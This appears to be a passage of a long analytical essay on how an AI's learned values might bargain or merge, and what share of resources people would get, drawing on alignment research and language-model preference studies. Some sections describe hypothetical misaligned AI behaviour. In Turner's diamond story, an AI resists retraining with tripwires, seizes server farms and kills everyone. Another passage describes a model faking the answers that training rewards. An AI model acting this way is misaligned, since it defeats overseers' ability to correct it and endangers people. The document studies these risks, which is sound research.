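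The Nash rule respects unanimity, but an agent that follows it does not maximize expected utility. The rule breaks the independence axiom, which requires that replacing one plan in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery's value unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with James, the donor who can't decide between poverty and animals. Suppose the rule ranks giving his whole budget to one cause as equal to giving it all to the other. By independence, a random choice between the causes should be just as good as either. But the random choice can have a larger product of gains, and the rule then ranks it higher.

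The same thing happens in the running example. If both sides get nothing without a deal, giving everything to either side has a product of zero, while the lottery with odds of 1 to 99 has a product of 0.946. Ranking options by their product therefore puts the lottery above both of its possible results, which an expected utility maximizer never does.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection by itself, since any rule that truly differs from a weighted sum must break some axiom of expected utility. In another of their examples, a person has equal credence in two theories, and a fair coin is about to land. One plan is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second, however the coin lands. The other plan has the same values after heads and the reverse after tails. A weighted average rates the plans equally, at 1.5. The Nash rule, with zero as the disagreement point, ranks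 the second plan higher, because it gives each theory 1.5 on average and 1.5 × 1.5 is more than 2 × 1. If the person considered only the case of tails, the rule would rank the plans equally, so its ranking for tails depends on what would have happened after heads.

### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, defends this kind of sensitivity. He uses the title as a name for a family of techniques that tend to maximize a geometric average, which multiplies quantities where an ordinary average adds them. Maximizing a geometric average is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm. The family includes Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, in which a gambler sizes each bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later essay on the series, explains that these techniques can favor randomizing because when two parties'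 average utilities are multiplied, a mixture of actions can score higher than any single action. The essay adds that Garrabrant uses "policy" to mean a set of probabilities for the available actions.

Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, using the example of a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They will go to California if he gets the offer. Since that would satisfy Bob so well, they plan to move to Atlanta if he doesn't. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference between Boston and Atlanta, which independence forbids.

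A standard warning is that a trader could exploit such preferences. When the job falls through, the trader offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they are keeping to the plan they would have made before they knew about the job. One reader objected that the couple could do better with insurance, by moving to Boston and having Bob more than compensate Alice. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximize the sum and make a side payment if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he had assumed that they couldn't.

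An AI that divides stars between two linear values is close to the case he concedes, since stars can serve as the side payment. This still doesn't determine how much people get. The frontier is straight, so if the sum weights the two values at the frontier's exchange rate, moving a star from one to the other leaves the sum unchanged. Bargaining would still have to set the size of the payment.

Keeping to an earlier plan could also go badly for people. Suppose the AI has an even chance of finding planets that are useful only for human settlement, and that settling them would raise the human term by 3 per cent of its range. Before the AI looks, the expected gain to the human term is 1.5 per cent. If the human term has a bargaining weight of 0.01 and no term gets anything without a deal, a plan made at that point under the Nash rule gives people no share of the ordinary resources, whether or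 not the planets exist. If the planets don't exist, people end up with nothing, when they would have had 1 per cent of the ordinary resources if the AI had never considered the possibility.

### When one value becomes slightly more productive

On a straight frontier, a 1 per cent share for people is optimal only if the weights are equal, and then every other division is optimal too. Even a small change in how much the resources produce would break this tie. The table compares an AI that maximizes the equally weighted sum with one bound to give people 1 per cent.

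| Productivity of resources | People's share, equally weighted sum | People's share, binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both values | Any | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent higher for the dominant term | 0 | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent higher for the human term | 100 per cent | 1 per cent |

In the middle row, taking away people's 1 per cent raises the sum from 0.50495 to 0.505. An AI that maximizes the sum would do this even though the improvement is only a hundredth of 1 per cent. Repeating the Nash bargain after the change would still give people 1 per cent, because productivity cancels out of the product.

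Critch notes that weights can identify a flat stretch of the frontier but not a point on it, and that some points on the stretch may be worse for one party than no agreement. He suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. On the earlier measure of curvature, *g* = 0.01 would be enough to select a 1 per cent share for people but would do little to protect it. If the dominant term then became 1 per cent more productive, people's share would fall to 0.38 per cent. If it instead became 10 per cent more productive, their share would fall to about 0.00008 per cent. At *g* = 0.5, a 1 per cent increase in productivity would lower their share only to 0.99 per cent.

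A bargain between two linear values can protect the weaker one better than a fixed share does, provided it is made before anyone knows how productive the resources will be for each value. Suppose a unit of resources always produces 1 for the dominant term and is equally likely to produce any amount from 0.99 to 1.01 for the human term. A fixed 1 per cent share gives the human term 0.01 on average. The bargain could instead give the human term all the resources in the 1 per cent of cases where they produce the most for it, and nothing otherwise. The dominant term would still get 0.99 on average, while the human term would get about 0.0101. An AI could carry out this bargain by maximizing a weighted sum, with a weight of about 0.498 on the human term.

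When both values are linear, sharing is slightly wasteful, and the efficient agreement is a gamble that people lose 99 times out of 100. If the human term instead has diminishing returns, its negotiator would have good reason to refuse the gamble, which raises the average by only 1 per cent.

### Keeping the agreement

The gamble works only if the AI sticks to it after learning the result, because the losing value would then gain from bargaining again. If that value can still block the AI from acting, disagreement would again leave both sides with nothing, and the Nash rule would give people 1 per cent whichever side had won. Anticipating this would remove any reason to gamble in the first place. If the losing value cannot block the AI, the winner already holds everything and has no reason to negotiate.

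Trades that exchange the stars for Earth face the same difficulty. In the earlier example, people kept Earth and gave up their claim to everything else. Once the AI had begun to spread, the human term would score higher if the AI renegotiated the division of the stars, and the dominant term would score higher if the AI dismantled Earth. A permanent deal protects people from losing Earth, but it also stops them from asking for more if their bargaining position improves.

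Companies keep their contracts partly because courts can punish them if they don't. No court can enforce a bargain between an AI's values, so enforcement has to come from the AI's own motivations or design. If the dominant term can override that enforcement, the bargain lasts only as long as it serves the dominant term.

The AI might avoid the problem by rewriting itself so that the agreement becomes its only goal, a merger that some writers call a values handshake. It could adopt the sum of logarithms as its utility function. It would then have no reason to return to its old values, and it would keep giving people 1 per cent without any enforcement. But two linear values would both do better under a suitable version of the gamble, so they would agree to this merger only if they couldn't work out or carry out a more detailed contract. Curved values wouldn't have that problem, because a weighted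 sum of them can already give each value a share.

Critch also raises the problem that parties to a negotiation can gain by exaggerating what they would get without a deal or by misreporting their beliefs. Such dishonesty is probably less serious within one mind than between two nations, but only if the AI can inspect its own motivations accurately.

### Committees and contracts

An agent might also preserve a division among its values without having a single utility function. *Why Subagents?*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but prefers a pizza with both toppings to either. The agent isn't indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, since it won't switch even when switching is free. No utility function over toppings captures these preferences, but they match those of a committee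 in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both have to approve any change.

Nobody can exploit this agent by leading it through a circle of trades, because it only accepts trades that leave neither member worse off. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any set of preferences that contains no circles. His real-world example is financial markets, which are hard to exploit but in general have no utility function. Traders don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so a market's later behaviour depends on who got rich, even if prices end up the same.

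Such a committee would be good for people if they already had a share of the resources. Suppose the AI started by giving people 1 per cent, and the human term and the dominant term could each veto any change. The dominant term could never take that share away, even if the resources would be more productive elsewhere.

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who disputes Wentworth's view concedes that an agent can be impossible to exploit and still lack a utility function, but he also requires that the agent not pass up free gains. Wentworth was persuaded, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and David Lorell show how a committee with vetoes can miss gains that a contract would capture.

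In one example, John and David share a pizza and get a few random offers to exchange it for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John ranks anchovy below both, while David ranks it above both. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore miss the chance to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, which would leave them both better off.

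Under the contract, each of them gives up a veto. John stops blocking the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops blocking the move from anchovy to pepperoni. One of these moves might come up more often than the other, which would make the contract unfair. So when they sign it, they draw random numbers to decide whether each promise takes effect, and they set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, and nothing else changes. As long as a committee's preferences have gaps of this sort, another contract can improve on them. Once the gaps are gone, the committee acts like a single utility maximizer.

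In an AI, this would tend to turn vetoes into a weighted sum. A contract has to leave the human term at least as well off in expectation, but it might replace a secure 1 per cent of the stars with a small chance that the human term becomes the goal the AI maximizes. As before, whether people would welcome this depends on how well the human term reflects their dislike of risk.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and point out several gaps. The committee members in the example ignore the future when they vote on trades, yet they plan ahead when they sign the contract. If they could learn new facts, they would have to commit to a policy for every case instead of a fixed ranking. Real markets also provide some evidence against the conclusion. Most economists think that these markets don't behave like a single maximizer, which on this argument means that someone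 could get paid for arranging the missing contracts. Wentworth and Lorell treat that as a business opportunity, but the contracts may be missing because they cost more to arrange than they are worth. A superintelligence that could inspect and rewrite itself would presumably find them much easier to arrange.

### Values with different beliefs

In Harsanyi's theorem, every value assigns the same probabilities to events, whereas Critch's main result covers parties that disagree about those probabilities. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each of them then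 expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake equally.

A robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights can't follow this plan. If Alice's weight is below a third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake. If her weight is between a third and two-thirds, it cuts the cake in half, and above two-thirds it gives her all of it. The colour can matter only when two options tie, and Critch shows that the robot can't follow the plan even then.

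Critch proves that an efficient robot must change the weights as it learns, multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them. If they had agreed about the probabilities, the weights would have stayed the same, and the robot would have maximized Harsanyi's sum. *Why Not Subagents?* likewise suggests that committee members with different beliefs may need to include bets or insurance in their contracts.

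The shift could be large. Suppose the human term starts with a weight of 0.01 and has its own set of predictions, separate from the dominant term's. If the AI then observes something ten times as likely under the human term's predictions as under the dominant term's, the odds between the two weights go from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, which raises the human term's weight to about 9 per cent. Another observation like it makes the odds 100 to 99, which gives the human term slightly more than half the weight. If returns are linear and resources are equally productive for both terms, people then get everything. Failed predictions would reduce the human term's weight just as quickly. Critch suggests that people who update their values this way might feel as if they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

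These shifts also depend on the parties knowing each other's beliefs and continuing to disagree. That seems unlikely in a superintelligence whose goals all rely on the same predictions. It would be more plausible in a system whose motivations each came with their own expectations and never fully merged. In either case, efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, even a policy that ignores one party entirely can be efficient.

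## How learned motivations might settle their conflicts

The weighted sum and the Nash bargain both start with complete values, each of which ranks every possible use of the universe. Training might produce something much less complete. Developers shape many AI systems partly through reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, for the result. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal connections to make similar behaviour more or less likely. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of the motivations that this kind of learning produces.

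They were writing mainly about people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby.

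A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. Turner thinks this explains why people tend to care more about those they can see. They learned most of their caring habits around other people, so being around people activates those habits.

### A concern that depends on context

An AI could learn concern for people in the same way, with the same limits. Suppose its training rewards it for helping the people it talks to and never involves dividing up galaxies. Its concern for people has a strength of 3 when it is talking to someone and 0 when it is planning how to use distant matter, while its other values always have a strength of 1. Returns are logarithmic, so each value gets a share proportional to its strength at the time.

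| What the AI is deciding | Strength of concern for people | Strength of other ends | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to spend an hour with a user | 3 | 1 | 75 per cent |
| How to use a distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| How to use the same galaxy, after reading a proposal to settle people there | 0.5 | 1 | 33 per cent |

If 99 out of 100 decisions are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, people get 74 per cent on average. An observer who thought the AI was maximizing a fixed weighted sum would expect them to get about 74 per cent of the galaxies too. They get none, because the AI's concern for them is switched off when it makes that decision, and a concern that is switched off has no effect even if its returns are logarithmic.

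The last two rows are about the same galaxy, but the answer changes because the proposal made the superintelligence think of people. Fixed weights would give the same answer in both rows.

This isn't a negotiation either. No active part of the AI represents people while it plans what to do with the galaxy, so there is nothing to negotiate with. Pope and Turner originally compared most shards to bacteria or thermostats and said they were not full agents. But LessWrong's wiki entry *Shard Theory* suggests that large neural networks could contain shards intelligent enough for negotiation to be a good model of how they interact.

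### Turner's diamond story

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) tells the story of an AI whose developers want it to make diamonds, a simpler goal than human welfare. Turner offers the story as a template and expects many of its details to be wrong. He isn't aiming for an AI that cares only about diamonds, which he considers unnatural and extremely hard to build. He suggests that the equivalent for human welfare would be an AI that really helps people "among other goals".

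The AI first learns general concepts, including diamonds, by predicting large amounts of data and imitating people. The developers then put it in a robot's body and reward it for approaching diamonds. They sometimes swap the diamond for a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs, and penalize it for approaching those. The simplest change that fits these rewards is a reflex to approach nearby diamonds, which is the first diamond shard.

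The AI then trains on harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. The diamond shard contributes to success in all of them, so it grows stronger and becomes active in most situations. The AI also acquires shards for winning games, gaining power and human approval. Approval caused few of its rewards, so the approval shard stays weak and is active mainly near humans in the setting where training began.

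A commenter doubts that training would favour the diamond shard so heavily. Each training step strengthens everything that would have contributed to the right result, and the commenter suspects that very large networks retain many such influences instead of building on whichever came first. If so, a mature AI might have more values than the one Turner describes. A weak concern for people would be more likely to persist, but it would also compete with more values.

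Turner's developers also offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and they reward the gamble. This pushes the diamond shard towards linear returns. An agent whose curvature *g*, as measured earlier, is above about 0.24 would prefer the two diamonds, so the training discourages curvature that high. If the human term and a single dominant end both had *g* = 0.24, people would get less than a hundred-millionth of the resources with a weight of 0.01. But Turner expects the effect mainly in decisions that the AI represents in a similar way, so it might not extend from choices about a few diamonds to choices about a galaxy.

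The AI then becomes reflective. It is still learning to predict its observations, which depend on its actions, so it learns to predict its own behavior. Turner imagines wanting pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. If he overlooked this, he would wrongly predict that he could walk past the bag and leave the house without eating any.

Once the AI can foresee how further training would change its values, it tries to prevent the change. An AI motivated mainly by diamonds rejects plans that would produce a successor that cares less about them, because that successor would make fewer diamonds. It might set tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values drift, or cap the strength of particular shards. Turner also mentions the risk of an "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly steer the AI toward changes that favour them. Meanwhile, the AI takes over server farms around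 the world and kills everyone. Turner allows this because the story is only about whether the AI ends up making diamonds.

Finally, the shards merge. Before then, they sometimes conflict. For example, the shard for looking at diamonds might lead the AI to visit one nearby and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring the 100 first and looking at the nearby one afterwards would serve both motives better. The AI therefore rewrites itself to remove such conflicts and ends up with one stable utility function that applies in every situation. Turner calls this a values handshake among the shards active at the time.

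That condition could be disastrous for people. The shard for human approval is active near humans, and by the time of the handshake the AI has killed them all. In the two-context example, a handshake during a conversation would give concern for people three-quarters of the total strength, while a handshake during work on distant galaxies would leave it out.

A shard could also be left out because it is too weak. Turner expects the strength of a learned value to depend smoothly on how consistently the developers reward it, except at the low end. He says a shard at that end might never connect to the AI's planning, might play no part in its reflection, or might not form at all. If a concern with a weight of 0.01 falls in that range, it would be left out of both a weighted sum and a bargain.

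Turner is more hopeful about shards that do take part. In a later exchange with Nate Soares, he said he expected the merged utility function to reflect trade between shards, with different resources going to different values, though he added that it might not. For instance, making staples and making diamonds both use matter and energy, but one kind of comet may be better for staples and another for diamonds. A linear weighted sum would also match comets to uses, but a value with a weight of 0.01 would have to pass the 99-to-1 test for each comet.

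### Which shards survive reflection

In a critique of the diamond story, Soares argues that what shards become under reflection depends heavily on how the AI resolves its inner conflicts. He suggests that most people care too much about others to kill a hundred thousand of them one by one, yet a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this about themselves might decide to care about people even when they are out of sight, or to care about the people in front of them no more than they care about people in the abstract.

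The AI in the table faces the same choice. If it extends its concern for people from conversations to galaxies, people get 75 per cent of the universe. If it extends its indifference from galaxies to conversations, they lose even the hour of its time. It could also average the strengths, but the result depends on what it averages over. The concern has an average strength of 2.97 across decisions, which still gives people about 75 per cent. Its average is almost zero if each decision is weighted by the resources at stake, because nearly all the resources are in distant galaxies.

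The strongest motive does not necessarily win. Soares gives the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. After thinking it over, the person may lose the enjoyment and keep the unease.

Turner replied that loudness is still some evidence, since people are more likely to endorse what they often enjoy. But he agreed that influence in one context is not enough, and that a shard would also have to be active broadly and during reflection. He thinks the mockery is vulnerable because it directly opposes kindness, whereas staples and diamonds only compete for materials. On this view, a concern for people would be fairly safe from deliberate removal, because most of the AI's other ends would compete with it for matter but not directly oppose it, though it could still be left out if it was inactive.

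A commenter under Soares's critique expects almost all shards to lose out. The final utility function would mostly extend the one or very few shards most closely tied to reflective thought, such as a drive to do science or gain power. The commenter feels an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, but doesn't consider eating it a fundamental moral value and plans around the urge. An AI's concern for people might be a similar urge, outside the system that does the planning.

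Another commenter points out that reflection is a context like any other. Developers could have the AI reflect during training and reward it for concluding that it wants what they hope it wants. That might work if they started early enough, but an AI that already understood its training could give the rewarded answer without meaning it.

The commenters also disagreed about what human history shows. One doubted that people would stop having children as they became more capable just because they had also picked up drives like curiosity. Another replied that better-educated and richer people have fewer children, and that contraception and wealth have let people pursue other wants instead of having children. Birth rates that stay below replacement eventually lead to zero descendants, even if the rates never reach zero. So far, the desire for children has weakened relative to other wants without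 disappearing, whereas under a linear sum a losing value would get nothing.

### Whether the result is an ordinary maximizer

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, asked Turner whether an AI made of shards wouldn't eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer, because either the shards would agree on a utility function or some of them would take control. Turner answered that a wide range of such minds would, but that this was a fairly mild claim. He imagined an agent that cares about both dogs and diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs while working, it ends up with fewer of each, so both shards favour a change that stops the daydreaming.

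Turner sees a utility function as a tool that the agent adopts for making decisions. On this view, the agent would reject a function that would foreseeably fill half the universe with "dog-squiggles" and half with "diamond-squiggles", objects that technically satisfy the function but aren't dogs or diamonds in any ordinary sense.

Dai wasn't reassured. Individual shards may not be very intelligent, so they might agree to a bad utility function by mistake. Competition might also force an AI to become more of a maximizer before it was ready. Even a function that suited the AI might be bad for people, unless the AI's shards had the same values and relative strengths as human ones.

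If Turner is right, bargaining and maximizing a sum may be two stages of one process. The shards would first settle on a utility function, and the AI would then maximize it. By Harsanyi's theorem, the function would be a weighted sum of the shards' utilities if it respected their unanimous preferences. People's share would depend on whether the function had linear or diminishing returns.

Training might not determine which of these an AI would choose. An AI that had learned to care about people by helping users would not have settled whether a second galaxy for people was worth as much as the first. It would have to work that out as it merged its motivations, and a small difference in how it did this could decide who got most of the universe.

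### Systematizing values

Critics, including former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, complained that shard theory skips the most important step. It begins with reflexes like "if a diamond is near, approach it" and ends with shards that have beliefs, desires and negotiating positions, but it doesn't explain how the reflexes develop into such shards. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial and said he had been working on pseudocode for how an AI made of shards could plan reflectively. Ngo has proposed two ways of filling the gap.

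Ngo's *Value systematization* describes an agent learning to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions and replaces many of them with a concern for total welfare. Someone who strongly valued honesty might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever lying is useful. Ngo also describes the process in terms of shards, whose negotiations might produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power.

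An AI's concern for people could lose its influence this way even if none of its other values opposed it. Ngo imagines an AI that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs, and systematizes the two into "benevolence towards other agents". People would still matter to this AI, but only as a few billion agents among however many it could create. If it instead combined curiosity, access to tools and the stockpiling of resources into a desire for power over the world, its concern for people would remain separate. Ngo points out that when all but one of an AI's values merge, the unmerged one accounts for a disproportionate share of the remaining complexity, so discarding it would greatly simplify the AI's values.

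Ngo calls the opposing pressure conservatism, meaning the preservation of existing values and goals. He thinks early human-level AIs may be more conservative than people, because their networks can be larger than human brains and have less need to economize. Training also changes a network's values only gradually by default.

A commenter asked why a mind would rewrite its values, since one that cares about three things could use a fourth that summarizes them for quick calculations and go on caring about the three. Ngo answered that unsystematic values often give no definite answer when they conflict, and that a very capable mind would probably correct parts of its thinking that didn't make sense. Another reader asked why the mind couldn't follow whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people often do. For an AI with the strengths in the table, following the stronger value would again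 leave people with no galaxies.

The first commenter did see a reason to delete some values. He imagined a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The consequences would always outweigh the thrill, so he might as well train himself out of the urge and avoid having to consider it. An AI that maximized a linear sum could treat a term for human welfare with a weight of 0.01 the same way if it expected to face only decisions about ordinary resources, because deleting the term would change none of them. If the term sometimes won, as it did when leaving Earth alone was worth 500 units of human welfare, then by the commenter's logic the AI would do better to keep a trimmed version that became active only in such cases, which would amount to a shard.

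### Goals as members of a coalition

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* gives existing goals more power to resist change. It treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, which has to bargain with the rest. The result depends heavily on the starting point. An unsophisticated goal can keep its influence because it gained it early, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does.

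This could be the most favourable picture so far for an AI's concern for people. Ngo suggests that a part of the AI that shared human values might gain influence because it could easily warn humans about the other parts, even if it never did. This credible threat would give that part something to bargain with. But the threat would last only while humans could act on a warning, so that part would have to secure a lasting agreement before the AI took control.

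Ngo admits that it isn't clear what would make such an agreement binding, since later versions of an agent may find their predecessors' promises burdensome and foolish. He tentatively suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep its own. He adds that honouring old wishes usually gets easier as an agent becomes smarter and richer, and he hopes that AIs will likewise honour the wishes of humans, though he warns against wishful thinking. But if the dominant term in an agent's values is linear in resources, the agent might not honour those wishes even when doing so would take few resources.

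In later work, Ngo considers rules under which each part of an agent controls one type of decision. For example, an AI's concern for people could control every decision about Earth, while its other goals control the rest. Shards already work in a similar way. Such a rule would save Earth but give people no distant stars.

One critic compared a successful coalition to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialized organisms that looks and acts like a single jellyfish. He expects strong optimization to turn an agent's parts into components of one machine with one purpose, and thinks the parts might even choose a leader at random. Ngo replied that a random leader would be far from the Pareto frontier. That is right when good compromises exist, but when the frontier is straight, as in the running example, choosing a leader at random loses nothing.

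### What each model requires of the shards

A shard that favours people would need foresight to win a share of distant galaxies by bargaining. A reflex to be kind to whoever is present wouldn't be enough, because some part of the AI would have to predict what a proposed utility function would do to people over billions of years and count the harm against the proposal.

The shard would also need a way to penalize refusal, such as a veto, which doesn't require intelligence, or the ability to alert humans. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to describe how several probability distributions combine into one agent, using two classic rules for pooling probabilities. The linear rule takes a weighted average of the probabilities. The logarithmic rule raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales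 the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the dominant part of an AI assigns dismantling Earth a probability of 90 per cent, and the part that cares about people assigns it zero. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the linear rule gives a probability of 89 per cent. The logarithmic rule gives zero, so the second part has a veto. But if the second part assigns a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the logarithmic rule gives 88 per cent. Neural networks that convert scores into probabilities in the usual way never assign exactly zero, so this veto would be very fragile.

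The shard would also have to be active when the AI settled its values. Foresight could help here too, because a shard active during an earlier conversation might lead the AI to schedule the settlement for a time when it would be thinking about people.

A weighted sum requires neither foresight nor a veto, and it counts every value, even one that nothing has brought to mind. But it requires a score for every outcome under every value, all on a common scale. The strengths in the two-context example measure only how much each shard influences the AI's next action in a given situation, so they are not such a scale. The AI was never trained to compare an hour of a user's time with a galaxy, so it would have to set the exchange rate itself.

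## What trained systems show

An early experiment on how a trained system handles competing goals used a small neural network that solves mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares, so looking for cheese and heading for the corner led to much the same behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved the cheese elsewhere to see which of the two the network had learned.

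The network had learned to pursue both the cheese and the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues recorded 5,239 runs in which the paths to the two split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs, and otherwise it usually headed towards the top right. Its choice depended on the layout of the maze. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. One of these was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps. Straight-line distance is of little use for planning a route around walls, so the network was apparently drawn to cheese that looked close. Shard theory describes learned motivations as context-dependent in this way.

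The 71.4 per cent is a frequency, not a weight, and it would probably fall if the cheese were further away. The experiment also can't distinguish a weighted sum from a bargain, because the network could go only one way at each split and had nothing to divide.

Mini and colleagues also found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network followed the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent.

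They then computed a "cheese vector", the difference in the layer's activity with and without cheese, and a similar vector for the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the network seek cheese less, adding the corner vector made it seek the corner more, and doing both at once had both effects. The two goals therefore seem to be partly separate inside the network. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it seek the corner less. If the vectors worked like the weights in a sum, both adding and subtracting each one should have had an effect.

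Two related networks trained with the cheese always in the corner square or one of the squares nearest to it. Neither went after cheese outside the top-right block. Similarly, an AI might not come to care about people if caring about them and following instructions always led to the same behaviour throughout training.

By 2023 researchers were also steering language models by adding vectors to their internal activity. Most of the later evidence about how trained systems rank outcomes comes from language models, which can answer questions about many kinds of outcomes.

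### Fitting one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

They then tried to summarize each model's answers with one utility function. They assumed that the utility a model assigns to an outcome varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

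P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model picks the first 84 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the averages and variances that best matched some of the answers and tested them on the rest.

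As models got larger, the fit improved and they had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1 per cent for the largest models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted separate utilities for saving people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and for political policies. These utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

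A utility function that fits a model's choices well doesn't show how the model combines its values. An AI that ranked every guaranteed division of the stars by the Nash product would have no circular preferences, and one utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Gambles can distinguish the Nash rule from a weighted sum, because under the Nash rule a lottery can rank above both of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rated gambles closer to the average utility of their results. This is some evidence against the Nash rule, but a gamble such as an even chance of $100 or nothing doesn't set one value against another. The finding is no evidence against a sum of logarithms, which also obeys expected utility theory.

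### Diminishing returns and divided budgets

*Utility Engineering* also includes a test of diminishing returns. The researchers asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the quantity. The fit was often very good, though they left out cases where it was poor. They used the curves to calculate exchange rates and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

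With logarithmic values, people would get a share in proportion to their weight, so this result seems encouraging. But each outcome involved only one kind of good, and the division of a budget depends on how a model values mixtures. Suppose an AI can save a million lives, *J* in Japan and *A* in the United States. Its utility might be either of these:

- ln(1 + *J*) + ln(1 + *A*/10)
- ln(1 + *J* + *A*/10)

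If *A* or *J* is zero, the two formulas are identical, so questions about one country at a time can't distinguish them. Both imply that saving ten Americans is as good as saving one Japanese person, and both are close to logarithmic for large numbers. But an AI using the first formula would save almost exactly half a million people in each country, whereas one using the second would save only Japanese people.

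The logarithmic shape may also reflect how language models compare numbers more than what they value. The fitted curve implies that a model chooses 2,000 lives over 1,000 about as reliably as 20 over 10, if the random variation is similar. A model that counted every life equally could do the same if it attended to ratios. GPT-5.6 was close to risk-neutral in the token gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues offered it, which fits linear returns better than logarithmic ones.

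A more direct test would have a model split budgets of different sizes. Two ends with logarithmic utility would keep the same shares at every size, whereas a logarithmic end competing with a linear one would lose share as the budget grew. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this test with prompts in which a model divides $20, $70 or $128 between itself and another player. But the prompts also describe the model as either generous or selfish, so the division depends partly on an assigned role.

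In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), language models divided goods and money among several people. All but Gemini 1.5 Pro most often used the money in a way that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities. Gemini more often prevented envy, mainly by throwing some of the money away. The other models may not have preferred to maximize the sum, since more of the possible answers did that than prevented envy. Their choices also don't show that they favoured corner solutions, because if a dollar adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it, every way of handing out all the money gives the same sum.

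### Whether the answers guide behaviour

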